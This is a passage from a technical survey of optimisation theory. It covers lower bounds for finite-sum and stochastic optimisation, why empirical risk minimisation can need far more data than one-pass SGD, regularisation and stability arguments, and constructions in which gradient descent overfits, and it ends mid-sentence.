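The theorem requires κ to be more than 161n, so it does not cover the example in the table. *Dimension-Free Iteration Complexity of Finite Sum Optimization Problems* (Arjevani and Shamir, 2016) gives a lower bound that does, but only for methods whose step sizes and other coefficients are fixed independently of the oracle's answers, such as SAG and SVRG. The bound is n + √(n(κ − 1)) log(1/ε), up to logarithms of the parameters. In the example this is about 240,000, compared with 1.4 million for SVRG.

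Arjevani and Shamir's proof turns optimisation into polynomial approximation. The function bw²/2 − w, where b is an unknown curvature between α and L, has its minimiser at 1/b. A method that starts at 0 with preset step sizes reaches, after k steps, a point that is a polynomial in b of degree less than k. For the method to succeed for every b, this polynomial must be close to 1/b on the whole interval from α to L, and a theorem of Chebyshev from 1899 limits how fast that approximation can improve. For finite sums, they hide the unknown parameter in one of the n examples.

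The chain constructions need a dimension that grows with the number of queries, but this argument works in two dimensions. It covers every order of drawing the examples, so shuffling the data instead of sampling with replacement can save at most logarithmic factors in the worst case. It does not cover methods that adapt to the function, such as quasi-Newton methods, which estimate the curvature from earlier gradients.

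### Finite-sum results from late 2026

The bound's factor of √n rises to n^(3/4) if the losses are smooth only on average over the examples. Dongruo Zhou and Quanquan Gu proved this, as *Lower Complexity Bounds of Finite-Sum Optimization Problems* (2021) recounts.

A similar difference appears when the oracle also returns second derivatives. *An Optimal Second-Order Algorithm for Finite-Sum Optimization under Average Smoothness and Convexity* (Tsedenov and Kovalev, 2026) assumes that the second derivatives change at a bounded rate on average over the examples. The optimal number of queries is then of order n + n^(6/7)/ε^(2/7), up to logarithms. The lower bound covers methods that build each new point from the answers received so far. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Convex Finite-Sum Optimization under Individual Smoothness* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the condition holds for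 every example separately. It reduces the second term to n^(5/7)/ε^(2/7) and proves a matching lower bound. For n = 10⁵ and ε = 10⁻⁶, with all other constants set to 1, the two formulas give 1.1 million and 290,000 queries.

Rudomanov, Fomin and colleagues (2026), in *Descending Everest, Part II*, return to first-order queries and extend their result for curvature of up to L₀ + L₁‖∇f‖ from a single function to a finite sum. With a sum, a new difficulty arises. At the minimum of the average, the individual slopes cancel but may still be large, and then the individual curvatures are large too. The number of queries needed therefore depends on how much the examples disagree. Let δ be the difference between the minimum of the average loss and the average of the separate minima. Up to logarithmic factors, the optimal number of queries for any randomised method is

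n(1 + (L₁R)^(2/3)) + √(n(L₀ + L₁²δ)R²/ε + n(L₁R)²),

where R bounds the distance from the start to a minimiser. With L₁ = 0 it reduces to the known formula for smooth convex losses, n + √(nL₀R²/ε).

*Optimal Oracle Complexity for Finite-Sum Monotone Inclusions* (2026) also uses chains spread over the examples, but for a class of root-finding problems rather than minimisation. Each query again reveals at most one more coordinate of the queried component's chain, however the algorithm divides its queries among the components.

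### Non-convex losses

*Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2019) shows that, for non-convex losses, finding a point where the gradient has length at most ε takes at least order ΔLσ²/ε⁴ queries to a noisy oracle. Here Δ is how far the initial loss is above its lowest value, L bounds how fast the gradient of the average loss changes, and σ² is the variance of the noise. SGD attains this rate. The bound is the number of queries needed without noise, ΔL/ε², multiplied by the number needed to estimate one gradient, σ²/ε². In the convex case, the two numbers are added instead.

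They multiply because the noise slows the discovery of every link in the chain. The oracle reveals the next link only with probability p of order ε²/σ², so finding each link takes about 1/p queries.

Evaluating each example at two points improves the optimal rate to 1/ε³ if the gradients on individual examples also change at a bounded rate, in the mean-square sense. Without this condition, a gradient at a nearby point does not predict the current one, so evaluating the same example at several points does not improve the rate.

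Arjevani and colleagues then let the algorithm choose the example, as it can with stored data. An algorithm could get around the original construction by finding one informative example and querying it repeatedly. They prevent this by giving every example a separate random bit for each link, so an example that reveals one link is no more likely to reveal the next. Without the extra smoothness condition, the 1/ε⁴ bound still holds. They prove it for methods that move only in coordinates where some earlier gradient was non-zero, and state that their techniques extend it to all randomised methods.

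With T links and p = 1/N, the construction uses n = Nᵀ examples. For N = T = 100 that is 10²⁰⁰, far more than any dataset could hold. Arjevani and colleagues left open whether the bound holds for smaller n. It can't hold for n much below σ²/ε², because gradient descent on the full average needs only order nΔL/ε² single-example gradients, which would then be fewer than the bound requires.

For smooth losses and moderate n, the variance-reduction method SPIDER needs order √n/ε² gradients, while gradient descent needs n/ε², so at n = 10⁵ SPIDER needs about 300 times fewer. In related settings, Zhou and Gu (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Smooth Nonconvex Finite-Sum Optimization*, showed that several existing first-order methods are optimal up to logarithmic factors. Wu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Matching Upper and Lower Bounds for Higher-Order Nonconvex Finite-Sum Optimization*, found the exact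 order for oracles that return second or higher derivatives, closing a gap of √n between the earlier bounds. Their lower bound holds for every randomised algorithm, even one with unlimited computation between queries.

### When lower training risk stops helping

All these results concern the training risk. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, asked how much of the improvement carries over to new examples. Let w_ρ be the output of a method that stops within ρ of the lowest training risk. Its excess risk is

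F(w_ρ) − F(w⋆) = [F(ŵ) − F(w⋆)] + [F(w_ρ) − F(ŵ)].

The first bracket is the estimation error, which comes from having only n examples. The second is the optimisation error, which comes from stopping early. (A third term, the approximation error, compares w⋆ with the best predictor of any kind, and neither more data nor more steps can change it.) For linear predictors with d parameters, uniform convergence bounds the sum of the two brackets by a constant times √(d/n) + ρ. Under stronger assumptions the √(d/n) term improves to one that falls almost as fast as d/n, but the ρ term is unchanged. Once ρ is well below the estimation error, further optimisation hardly improves the bound.

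In the example with n = 10⁵ and κ = 10³, SGD's training error after T random draws is of order κ/T. The same analysis applied to fresh examples bounds the excess risk, so a single pass guarantees an excess risk of order κ/n = 0.01. Ignoring constants, suppose the estimation error of ERM is also 0.01. SVRG reaches ρ = 0.001 after about 700,000 gradients, which brings the sum of ρ and the estimation error to 0.011. Another 700,000 gradients reduce ρ to 10⁻⁶, but the sum falls by less than 0.001.

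Woodworth and Srebro found a similar threshold for Lipschitz losses on a ball. With their oracle, some methods need far fewer queries than SGD when the target error ε is well below RG/√n. When the target is RG/√n or more, SGD needs at most about n draws, and no method improves on it by more than a constant factor. The proof of that lower bound again uses a biased coin. In the worst case, n examples determine the population risk only to within RG/√n, so faster training methods start to help only when the target error is smaller than that.

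When computing time is limited, the algorithm that minimises the training objective most slowly can still learn best. In Bottou and Bousquet's analysis, the time SGD needs to reach an excess risk of ε grows like 1/ε, whereas the time for gradient descent grows at a rate between 1/ε and 1/ε², times logarithmic factors. SGD can use the time it saves to process more examples. However, their bound for SGD contains κ² rather than κ, so for badly conditioned problems the advantage may appear only at very small ε.

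These are upper bounds, and test results can differ from them. Le Roux and colleagues trained logistic regression on half of each of five datasets and tested it on the other half. They did not expect SAG's exponential rate to carry over to the test loss, but SAG often reached the lowest test loss in fewer passes than the other methods.

A learner with a fixed dataset and plenty of time has what Bottou and Bousquet call a small-scale problem, however large the dataset is. Any convergent method can then make the optimisation error negligible, so a faster one only saves time. The estimation error of ERM remains, and on some convex problems it is much larger than the error of a single pass of SGD.

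## When minimising training risk needs more data

For linear predictors, ERM needs about as many examples as one-pass SGD. For other convex losses, ERM can need far more, because in high dimensions some vector may fit the whole sample by chance.

### A feature missing from the sample

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found the first problem of this kind. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, give it in a slightly simpler form. Each example z is a list of d features, and each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The loss is

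f(w,z) = z(1)w(1)² + … + z(d)w(d)²

for w in the unit ball. A weight on feature i therefore costs something only on examples where that feature is 1. This happens half the time, so the population risk is F(w) = ‖w‖²/2, and the best vector is 0, with no risk at all.

Let n = 10 and d = 1,024, and write the sample as a table with 10 rows and 1,024 columns. A given column consists entirely of zeros with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024, so the table has one such column on average. The chance of at least one is

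1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^1,024 ≈ 0.63.

Suppose column j is all zeros, and let eⱼ be the vector with weight 1 on feature j and 0 elsewhere. Then eⱼ has zero loss on all ten examples. Since the loss is never negative, eⱼ minimises the training risk, but its population risk is 1/2.

One-pass SGD starts at 0 here, where every gradient is 0, so it never moves. In the original version, each example also contains a centre x, and the loss is the distance from w to x, measured only over the features that equal 1. The learner then has to locate a centre from observations with missing entries, and starting at 0 no longer gives SGD an advantage. SGD still works because this loss is 1-Lipschitz, which guarantees an expected excess risk of at most 0.1 with n = 100. With d = 2¹⁰⁰, there is still a 63 per cent chance that some feature is missing from all 100 examples and ERM finds a vector with an excess risk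 of 1/2. In infinitely many dimensions, any finite sample is missing some feature with probability 1, so such a minimiser exists however large the sample is.

In a fixed dimension, however, this failure quickly becomes unlikely as the number of examples grows. With a million features, the chance that at least one is missing from all 30 examples is only about 0.1 per cent. The number of examples ERM needs in this problem grows like log d.

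### Making the bad minimiser unique

In the example, ERM has a choice of minimisers. The vector 0 also has zero training risk, and a sensible rule for breaking ties, such as taking the shortest vector, would select it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues removed the choice by adding the same small term to every loss:

0.01 Σᵢ 2⁻ⁱ(w(i) − 1)².

This term pulls every weight slightly towards 1, and because it is strictly convex, the training risk now has only one minimiser. If feature j is missing, no other term in the training risk depends on w(j), so without the constraint to the ball the minimiser would have w(j) = 1 and a length of at least 1. With the constraint, the minimiser must lie on the surface of the ball, since a minimiser in the interior would also be the minimiser over the whole space. Every vector of length 1 has a population risk of at least 1/2, while the risk at 0 is less than 0.01.

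The pull may be extremely weak. If the missing feature is number 500, its term is multiplied by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵³. Setting w(500) to 0 and every other weight to the value that minimises training risk gives a population risk of about 0.01 and a training risk within 3 × 10⁻¹⁵³ of the minimum. Ordinary computer arithmetic cannot represent such a small difference between two risks. Amir and colleagues therefore point out that a reasonable algorithm would not fail on this problem, because it would stop long before reaching the accuracy at which overfitting begins.

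### From features to directions

The example needs about 2ⁿ dimensions because d dimensions have only d perpendicular axes. Feldman (2016), in *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, replaced the axes with directions that are at least 60 degrees apart. A d-dimensional space contains at least 2^(d/6) such directions, so the number of dimensions can be proportional to n.

Let W be such a set of unit vectors. Each example is a random subset V of W that contains each direction with probability 1/2, and the loss is

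f(w,V) = max(1/2, the largest u·w over all u in V).

Like the coordinate maximum in Nemirovski's proof, this loss is convex and 1-Lipschitz. At a direction u in W, the loss is 1 if V contains u and 1/2 otherwise, since the inner product of u with any other direction in W is at most 1/2. The population risk at u is therefore 3/4, compared with a minimum of 1/2 at the origin. But if u is missing from all n subsets, the training risk there is 1/2, the lowest possible, so ERM may return u.

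A given direction is missing from all n examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With 2^(d/6) directions in d dimensions, the chance that at least one is missing exceeds 63 per cent when n is at most d/6. For n = 10, this takes only 60 dimensions instead of 1,024. In a million dimensions, ERM can fail even with 166,000 examples.

Feldman showed that the failure also occurs with simple losses. A random subset of W takes 2^(d/6) bits to describe, but if the directions come from an error-correcting code, d/2 different losses suffice, and a program can compute each one in time proportional to d. The failure persists when the losses are smooth. Feldman replaced the maximum with rounded bumps that do not overlap and still obtained an excess risk of 1/128 with n up to d/6.

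Without the Lipschitz condition, ERM can fail in two dimensions with any number of examples, even if the losses only take values between −1 and 1. The proof places many narrow bumps around the edge of a disc, and the bumps can be as steep as necessary.

### How many examples ERM needs

To see how the number of examples needed depends on the target error ε, let each subset contain a given direction with probability 2ε instead of 1/2. The excess risk at that direction is then ε. The direction is missing from all n examples with probability (1 − 2ε)ⁿ, or about e^(−2εn). Since the number of directions is exponential in d, some direction is likely to be missing until n is of order d/ε. The coin problem gives another lower bound on n, of order 1/ε².

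Yair Carmon, Roi Livni and Amir Yehudayoff proved that ERM never needs more than d/ε + 1/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors. Uniform convergence needs more, since Feldman showed that the training risk can differ from the population risk by ε at some vector until n is of order d/ε².

Coin tosses illustrate the difference between the two. A coin that shows heads with probability ε takes about 1/ε tosses to show its first head. Telling a coin with heads probability ½ + ε from a fair one takes about 1/ε² tosses, as in the coin problem. A misleading direction in Feldman's problem corresponds to a coin that has not shown heads yet, because ERM returns the direction only if its training risk is as low as that of the best vector. Uniform convergence fails as soon as the frequency of heads is wrong by about ε for any coin, including the nearly fair ones. At a direction corresponding to a nearly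 fair coin, the training risk might be 0.65 when the true risk is 0.75, but ERM still returns a vector with training risk 0.5 instead. With exponentially many directions, both numbers of tosses grow by a factor of about d.

A short argument extends this to all convex 1-Lipschitz losses on the unit ball. Split each loss at the best vector w⋆ into its tangent and a remainder:

f(w,z) = f(w⋆,z) + g_z·(w − w⋆) + r(w,z),

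where g_z is a subgradient at w⋆.

1. The tangent part is linear in w. Its sample average is therefore within order 1/√n of its expectation for all w at once, in any dimension. With a suitable choice of subgradients this expectation is never negative, because w⋆ minimises F.
2. Convexity makes the remainder non-negative, so it behaves like the coin with rare heads. If its expectation at some w is at least ε, its sample average falls below half the expectation with a probability that is exponentially small in εn.
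3. A grid that represents the ball to accuracy ε has about (1/ε)ᵈ points, ignoring constants. Once n exceeds d/ε by a logarithmic factor, every remainder of ε or more therefore shows at least half its size in the sample.

Moving away from w⋆ then raises the training risk by at least half as much as it raises the population risk, up to errors of order ε and 1/√n. An ERM has no higher training risk than w⋆, so its excess risk is at most of order ε + 1/√n.

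The next table compares the three requirements for a million parameters and a target error of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| What the sample must ensure | Examples needed | d = 10⁶, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform convergence | d/ε² | 100 million |
| Low excess risk for every ERM | d/ε + 1/ε² | 10 million |
| Low excess risk for one-pass SGD | 1/ε² | 100 |

The difference remains large with explicit constants. By Feldman's proof, ERM can have an excess risk of 0.1 more than half the time with as many as 312,500 examples, while 100 examples are enough for SGD to achieve an expected excess risk of 0.1.

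### Problems on which every ERM fails

These figures describe the worst minimiser of the training risk. In Feldman's problems the origin is also a minimiser, and it is the best possible answer. Feldman asked whether the only minimiser could be a bad one when d is proportional to n, and whether its training risk could be noticeably lower than that of any good vector.

Burla and Livni (2026) answered yes to both questions in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*. For every n, they construct a problem with d = 6n and convex 1-Lipschitz losses. With probability at least 1/2, every vector whose training risk is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum has excess risk above a positive constant that does not depend on n. One-pass SGD still learns the problem at the rate 1/√n.

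Adding a random linear term to each of Feldman's losses cannot reliably pull w away from the origin and towards a missing direction. Which directions are missing depends on the examples drawn, but the sample average of the linear terms is close to its expectation in every direction at once. Burla and Livni instead use the random terms to record the sample in one part of w, and a convex function to translate the record into a bad direction in the other part.

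The problem has 2n possible examples, all equally likely, so a sample of n misses at least half of them. The vector w has a message part with 2n coordinates, one for each possible example, and a code part with 4n coordinates. The loss has four components.

1. A linear term pushes the message coordinate of the current example down and all others slightly up. Averaged over the sample, this makes the coordinates of the examples in the sample negative and the rest positive. Averaged over the population, the pushes cancel.
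2. A linking term, the same for every example, depends on the signs in the message. An error-correcting code assigns a codeword to each pattern of signs, and the linking term falls as the code part of w moves towards the codeword for the current pattern.
3. A term like Feldman's raises the loss on example i if the code part is close to a codeword whose pattern has a plus for i.
4. Small quadratic terms make the minimiser unique.

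Suppose n = 3, and the sample consists of example 2 once and example 5 twice. The signs in the message are then +, −, +, +, −, +. At the codeword for this pattern, the third ingredient adds nothing to the loss on examples 2 and 5, so it does not raise the training risk. It does add to the loss on examples 1, 3, 4 and 6, and a new draw is one of these four with probability 2/3.

The linking term must be convex for the losses to be convex. Burla and Livni define it as the maximum of zero and a set of linear functions, one for each pattern of signs. They give the message much more influence than the code part, so the message alone determines which pattern's function is largest.

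The quadratic terms also explain the accuracy n^(−3/2), because they give the training risk a curvature λ of this order. Any vector whose training risk is within δ of the minimum must then lie within √(2δ/λ) of the minimiser, and if δ is a small enough fraction of λ, its population risk cannot be much lower than the minimiser's. For n = 10,000, n^(−3/2) is one millionth. A training program can reach this accuracy, unlike the 10⁻¹⁵³ of the earlier construction, and gradient descent can reach it if it runs for long enough.

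The constant in the theorem is small. Even with the best code the proof's assumptions allow, its lower bound on the excess risk of exact minimisers is below 0.006. The upper bound for SGD is 1/√n, so the two bounds show that SGD does better only when there are more than 28,000 examples. The theorem is about what happens as n and d grow together, and it does not show how badly ERM does on small samples.

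Burla and Livni relate their result to the popular explanation that large models generalise because a typical solution that fits the data already does well on new data. In their problem, a learner that picks at random among the vectors with nearly minimal training risk fails at least half the time. A convex loss is therefore not enough to ensure that a typical solution does well on new data.

What happens at accuracies between n^(−3/2) and n^(−1/2) is still an open question. For n = 10,000, that range is 0.000001 to 0.01. At an accuracy of order n^(−1/2), every problem has at least one vector that generalises well, and regularised ERM finds one.

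### What a penalty repairs

Regularised ERM minimises F_S(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖². In the example with a missing feature, even a moderate penalty solves the problem. With λ = 0.5, the penalty counteracts the small pull towards 1 and keeps a missing feature's weight at or below 0.02.

The general guarantee relies on algorithmic stability, which means replacing one example hardly changes the output. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues adapted the argument from Olivier Bousquet and André Elisseeff. Let ŵ minimise the penalised training risk, and let ŵ′ minimise it after a fresh example replaces zᵢ.

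1. Because of the penalty, the objective at ŵ′ exceeds its minimum by at least (λ/2)‖ŵ′ − ŵ‖².
2. It also exceeds the minimum by at most (2G/n)‖ŵ′ − ŵ‖. The two objectives differ only in one example, which has weight 1/n, and each loss involved is G-Lipschitz.
3. Together these give ‖ŵ′ − ŵ‖ ≤ 4G/(λn), so the loss on any example changes by at most 4G²/(λn).
4. The vector ŵ′ does not depend on zᵢ, so its expected loss on zᵢ equals the expected population risk of ŵ. The expected loss of ŵ on zᵢ, averaged over i, is its expected training risk. The expected generalisation gap is therefore at most 4G²/(λn).

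The penalty also has a cost. Since ŵ minimises the penalised objective, its training risk exceeds that of w⋆ by at most (λ/2)‖w⋆‖², which is at most λR²/2. Adding the two contributions gives

E[F(ŵ)] − F(w⋆) ≤ 4G²/(λn) + λR²/2.

With R = G = 1, the bound has the form 1/(λn) + λ, up to constants. A larger λ makes the output more stable but moves it further from the best vector. The bound is smallest at λ = √8·G/(R√n), where it equals √8·RG/√n, about 2.8 times the guarantee for one-pass SGD. In the comparison with d = 10⁶ and ε = 0.1, regularised ERM needs 800 examples.

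Uniform convergence still fails, but the proof does not use it. Adding the same penalty to F and F_S leaves their difference unchanged, so they still differ by 1/2 at a missing feature eⱼ. The guarantee is also consistent with Burla and Livni's theorem, because regularised ERM minimises F_S only approximately, to within order 1/√n.

Regularised ERM needs an accurate minimiser of its penalised objective, because an error of s in that objective can move w by √(2s/λ). For n = 10,000 and λ = 0.028, s must be at most about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ to keep the resulting change in risk below 0.01. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that this square-root dependence is unavoidable in general. In their original example, a weight of 0.01 on a missing feature raises the penalised objective by only 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ but the population risk by 0.005.

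Other ways of keeping w small cannot always replace the squared-length penalty. Feldman constructed problems on which ERM still fails after adding a multiple of the sum of the absolute weights. This penalty is linear where all weights are positive, so a linear term in the losses can cancel it. Shrinking the ball does not work either, because the radius needed in the missing-feature problem depends on the centre. If the centre is at 0, the radius must go to 0 as n grows, because ERM can put as much weight on a missing feature as the radius permits, but if the centre is at e₁, the radius must go to 1. A small squared-length penalty works in both cases because it noticeably affects only features about which the data provide almost no evidence.

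Stability also gives an upper bound of order G²/(λn) on the excess risk of plain ERM when the losses themselves have curvature λ. For λ between n^(−3/2) and n^(−1/2), Burla and Livni construct problems on which this excess risk is at least of order 1/(λn^(3/2)), which is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of √n. In their ICML 2026 slides, they still list as open both this gap and whether smooth losses allow the same failure.

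### When only the population risk is convex

The stability argument requires every loss to be convex, since otherwise the penalised training risk may not have curvature λ. But the proof for one-pass SGD applies the tangent inequality only to F, so the individual losses may be non-convex as long as their average is convex. Kale, Sekhari and Sridharan (2021), in *SGD*, use this difference to construct problems on which SGD attains the rate 1/√n and regularised ERM fails with every regulariser.

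In their construction, an example consists of a list x of 0/1 features, a sign y and a centre α, which is either 0 or one of the axis vectors eᵢ. The loss is

f(w,z) = y · (the distance from w to α over the features that equal 1 in x).

The sign y is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, and all examples share the same centre. When y = −1, the loss is an upside-down cone, which is not convex. The positive cones outweigh the negative ones on average, so the population risk is 0.2 times the expected distance. The population risk is therefore convex and at least 0.1‖w − α‖, so a vector with low excess risk must be close to α.

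Suppose that some feature j is 0 on every example with y = +1 and 1 on every example with y = −1. A given feature does this with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so if d is at least 2ⁿ, the probability that such a feature exists is at least about 63 per cent. Moving a distance t from the centre along feature j does not change the loss on the positive examples and lowers it by t on the negative ones. This reduces the training risk by about 0.4t but raises the population risk by 0.1t. Without a penalty, ERM moves as far in this direction as the allowed set permits.

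With α = e₁ and the penalty λ‖w‖², moving by t along feature j changes the objective by about −0.4t + λt², which is lowest at t = 0.2/λ. To keep the excess risk from this movement below 0.01, t must be at most 0.1, so λ must be at least 2. But with λ = 2, moving from e₁ to 0 reduces the penalty by 2 and raises the training risk by only about 0.1. Regularised ERM therefore returns a vector near 0, with an excess risk of about 0.1. With a smaller λ, the solution moves further along feature j instead.

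A rough argument shows why another regulariser R does no better. If the centre is 0 and j is the misleading feature, the training risk is about 0.4 lower at eⱼ than at 0, so R must be at least 0.4 higher at eⱼ than at 0. If the centre is eⱼ, the training risk is only about 0.1 higher at 0 than at eⱼ, so R can be at most 0.1 higher at eⱼ than at 0. Because any feature can be the misleading one, R needs a gap of at least 0.4 for most features, and it then fails when the centre is eⱼ for one of those features.

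Kale and colleagues prove that this holds even if the learner chooses the weight λ after seeing the data, provided that R is fixed in advance. R's dependence on the sample must be limited somehow, because otherwise R could have its minimum at the output of SGD and be very large elsewhere, and regularised ERM would return that output. A learner that looked at the examples directly could also find the centre from any one of them, but regularised ERM uses the examples only through their losses.

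According to implicit regularisation, a common explanation of SGD's success, SGD behaves as if it minimised the training risk plus some hidden penalty. This cannot be right for all problems with a convex population risk, because on these problems minimising the training risk plus any fixed penalty gives a bad vector, while SGD finds a good one. The explanation remains possible when every loss is convex, since minimising with a suitable penalty then achieves the same rate as SGD.

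The construction above uses exponentially many dimensions, but Kale and colleagues note that combining the random sign with Feldman's directions lets d be proportional to n. Another limitation is that no method can learn the problem on every distribution. If y is always −1, for instance, the population risk is an upside-down cone. They avoid this by modifying the loss. With one choice of the modified loss's parameters, SGD's excess risk is at most of order n^(−1/8) on every distribution, and at most of order 1/√n whenever the population risk is convex. For each regulariser, there is a distribution with convex population risk on which regularised ERM does no better than order n^(−1/4). With n = 10,000 and constants ignored, the excess risk on such a distribution is at least 0.1 for regularised ERM and at most 0.01 for SGD.

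Even F need not be convex. The proof for SGD works if, for some constant a,

F(w) − F(w⋆) ≤ a∇F(w)·(w − w⋆)

at every w. Kale and colleagues describe a small two-layer neural network and a distribution that satisfy this condition. SGD again attains the rate 1/√n, whereas ERM has at least a constant excess risk with probability 0.9 if d is at least 2ⁿ. In this network each unit of the first layer receives only one input. They leave open whether the same happens in networks with the usual connections.

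In another of their problems, repeated passes help. Each stored example consists of k independent parts, and one coordinate of w, which grows with every step, determines which part affects the gradient. Each new pass therefore uses a part that earlier passes did not use. After k passes, a version of SGD that holds back half the examples to choose among its outputs has an excess risk of order 1/√(nk), while a single pass cannot do better than order 1/√n and regularised ERM fails completely. This is consistent with the rule that rereading adds no information, because each example contains as much data as k ordinary ones.

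Kale and colleagues also construct a problem on which gradient descent on the training risk has an excess risk of at least order n^(−5/12), up to logarithmic factors, for every step size and number of steps. Ignoring those factors, the bound is 0.003 for n = 10⁶, compared with 0.001 for SGD. In one coordinate, the losses have random kinks that cancel in the population risk but leave flat stretches in the training risk. Gradient descent gets stuck on these stretches if its steps are shorter than about n^(−5/4). Longer steps avoid this but lead to overfitting in the other coordinates.

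## Gradient descent and repeated passes on one dataset

Gradient descent can overfit even when every loss is convex, although it starts at 0 and usually stops long before reaching an exact minimiser of the training risk. SGD can also overfit once it begins a second pass over the same examples. Whether either method overfits depends on the step size η, the number of steps T and how abruptly the slopes of the losses change. Unless stated otherwise, the figures are for 1-Lipschitz losses on the unit ball (R = G = 1), and both methods output the average of their points.

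### How far one example can move the output

Suppose we run GD on two datasets that differ in one example. If the two outputs are always within distance δ of each other, the expected generalisation gap is at most δ, by the same stability argument as for regularised ERM. The replaced example has weight 1/n in the training risk, so at each step it can push the two runs apart by at most 2η/n. The other n − 1 examples are the same in both runs, but the runs evaluate their gradients at different points. The effect on the distance depends on whether the losses are smooth.

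For a convex loss whose slope changes at a rate of at most L, a gradient step of size up to 2/L never increases the distance between two points. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, built their stability bound on this fact. Only the replaced example can then push the runs apart, so after T steps the distance is at most 2ηT/n. SGD on stored examples has the same bound on average, because it draws the replaced example about T/n times and each draw adds at most 2η. (For smooth losses that are not convex, they start from the observation that the two runs are identical until SGD first draws the replaced example, which usually takes many steps.)

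With n = T = 10,000 and η = 0.01, the generalisation gap is at most 0.02. If L is at most 100, GD brings the training risk to within 1/(2ηT) = 0.005 of its minimum, so the expected excess risk is at most 0.025.

Without smoothness, a step can drive two nearby points apart. Take the loss |w|, the points 0.001 and −0.001, and a step size of 0.1. The step moves the first point to −0.099 and the second to 0.099, so the distance grows from 0.002 to 0.198. Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020), in *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, worked out how much such steps can add up to. If g and g′ are subgradients of the same convex function at w and w′, then (g − g′)·(w − w′) is never negative, and therefore

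‖(w − ηg) − (w′ − ηg′)‖² ≤ ‖w − w′‖² + η²‖g − g′‖² ≤ ‖w − w′‖² + 4η².

The squared distance grows by at most 4η² per step, so this effect alone separates the runs by at most 2η√T. Bassily and colleagues also account for the replaced example and bound the distance by 4(η√T + ηT/n). They give high-dimensional examples where the distance is of this order.

Adding the optimisation error gives GD an excess risk of at most order

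1/(ηT) + η√T + ηT/n.

For n = T = 10,000 and η = 0.01, the middle term is 1, so the bound is useless. Shrinking η to 0.001 reduces the sum to about 0.2, close to the best possible with this many steps. To reach order 1/√n, GD can take T = n² steps of size η = n^(−3/2), which here means 100 million steps of size one millionth. Each of the three terms is then 0.01. Since every step uses all 10,000 examples, GD computes 10¹² single-example gradients, compared with 10,000 for one pass of SGD.

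### How gradient descent reaches a bad minimiser

Two outputs can be far apart without either being bad, so instability does not prove overfitting. In Bassily and colleagues' construction, all examples but one have the loss max(0, w(1), …, w(d)), and the loss of the exceptional one has a tiny negative slope in every coordinate. Without the exceptional example, GD stays at 0. With it, the first step makes every weight slightly positive, and each step after that lowers the largest weight by about η. After T steps, T of the weights are about −η, and GD is η√T away from 0. Both outputs still have nearly the lowest possible population risk.

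Amir and colleagues combined this example with the missing-feature problem, in which a feature that is 0 on all n examples can carry weight without raising the training risk. They proved that the excess risk of GD can be of order η√T + 1/(ηT), up to a constant maximum. *Never Go Full Batch (in Stochastic Convex Optimization)* (Amir, Carmon and colleagues, 2021) gives a related construction in which it is easy to see how GD finds the missing features. The examples are the same random lists of 0s and 1s, and the loss, in simplified form, is the sum of three terms.

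1. A penalty equal to the length of the vector of negative weights on the features that the example contains. Weights extremely close to 0 do not count.
2. A linear term with a tiny slope, which is γ for each feature that the example contains and −γ/(2n) for each feature that it lacks.
3. The term max(0, w(1), …, w(d)).

The third term has a corner at 0, where 0 is a valid subgradient, so the first step can follow the linear term alone. If a feature is missing from the whole sample, its average slope is −γ/(2n), and its weight becomes slightly positive. If at least one example contains the feature, the average slope is positive, and the weight becomes slightly negative. After one step, the positive weights are therefore exactly those of the missing features. From the second step on, the third term has slope 1 in the largest weight, which belongs to a missing feature, and GD lowers this weight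 by about η. The next step lowers the weight of another missing feature in the same way.

With n = 10 and d = 102,400, about 100 features are missing from all ten examples. After 100 steps of size 0.1, GD has a weight of about −0.1 on each missing feature. These weights don't affect the training risk, which is practically 0. But a new example contains about half of the missing features, so its loss is about 0.1·√50, or 0.7. Averaging the points GD visits reduces this to about 0.4, while the vector 0 has zero risk.

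Each of these steps reduces the training risk by almost nothing, because the largest weight was only just above 0. The step is still full length because the slope next to a corner doesn't shrink as the value approaches its minimum. A smooth loss cannot steer GD in this way, since its slope does shrink there. One-pass SGD may also move onto a feature that has been missing so far, but it avoids this problem because about half of the later examples contain that feature, and their penalty pushes the weight back.

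For any step size η, η√T + 1/(ηT) is at least 2/T^(1/4). GD therefore needs at least order 1/ε⁴ steps to guarantee excess risk ε on such problems, and the slow setting above needs only this order of steps.

### Fewer parameters

d must be about T·2ⁿ for T features to be missing from n examples. The first result therefore left open whether GD can overfit when there are only moderately more parameters than examples.

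In *The Dimension Strikes Back with Gradients*, Schliserman, Sherman and Koren (2024) reduced the number of parameters to order n² when T = n. They replaced the axes with Feldman's exponentially many directions, which fit into order n dimensions. These directions are not quite perpendicular, so successive steps along different ones would interfere. They therefore used T separate copies of Feldman's problem, and GD takes one small step in each copy, always along the same missing direction.

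With so few coordinates, signs can no longer mark every missing direction, so GD has to store the sample in another way. Each example carries a random slot number between 1 and n², and a linear term records a description of the example in that slot during the first step. All n examples get different slots about 60 per cent of the time. Another term is a maximum over all possible records. At the record of the actual sample, this term's slope points along a direction missing from that sample. Burla and Livni's linking term, which makes every ERM fail, works on the same principle.

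Schliserman and colleagues also made the losses differentiable, so the failure does not depend on which subgradient the oracle chooses at a corner. This is consistent with Hardt, Recht and Singer's result, because a function with very slightly rounded corners is differentiable, but its slope still changes extremely fast at those corners.

Livni then reduced the dimension to order n. One obstacle was that the coordinate maximum allows only one step per coordinate, so with T much larger than d, GD runs out of coordinates. Livni's steering term also depends on differences between coordinates, so GD can move weight from one coordinate to another and then fill the empty one again. With three coordinates and weights measured in units of η, the points are

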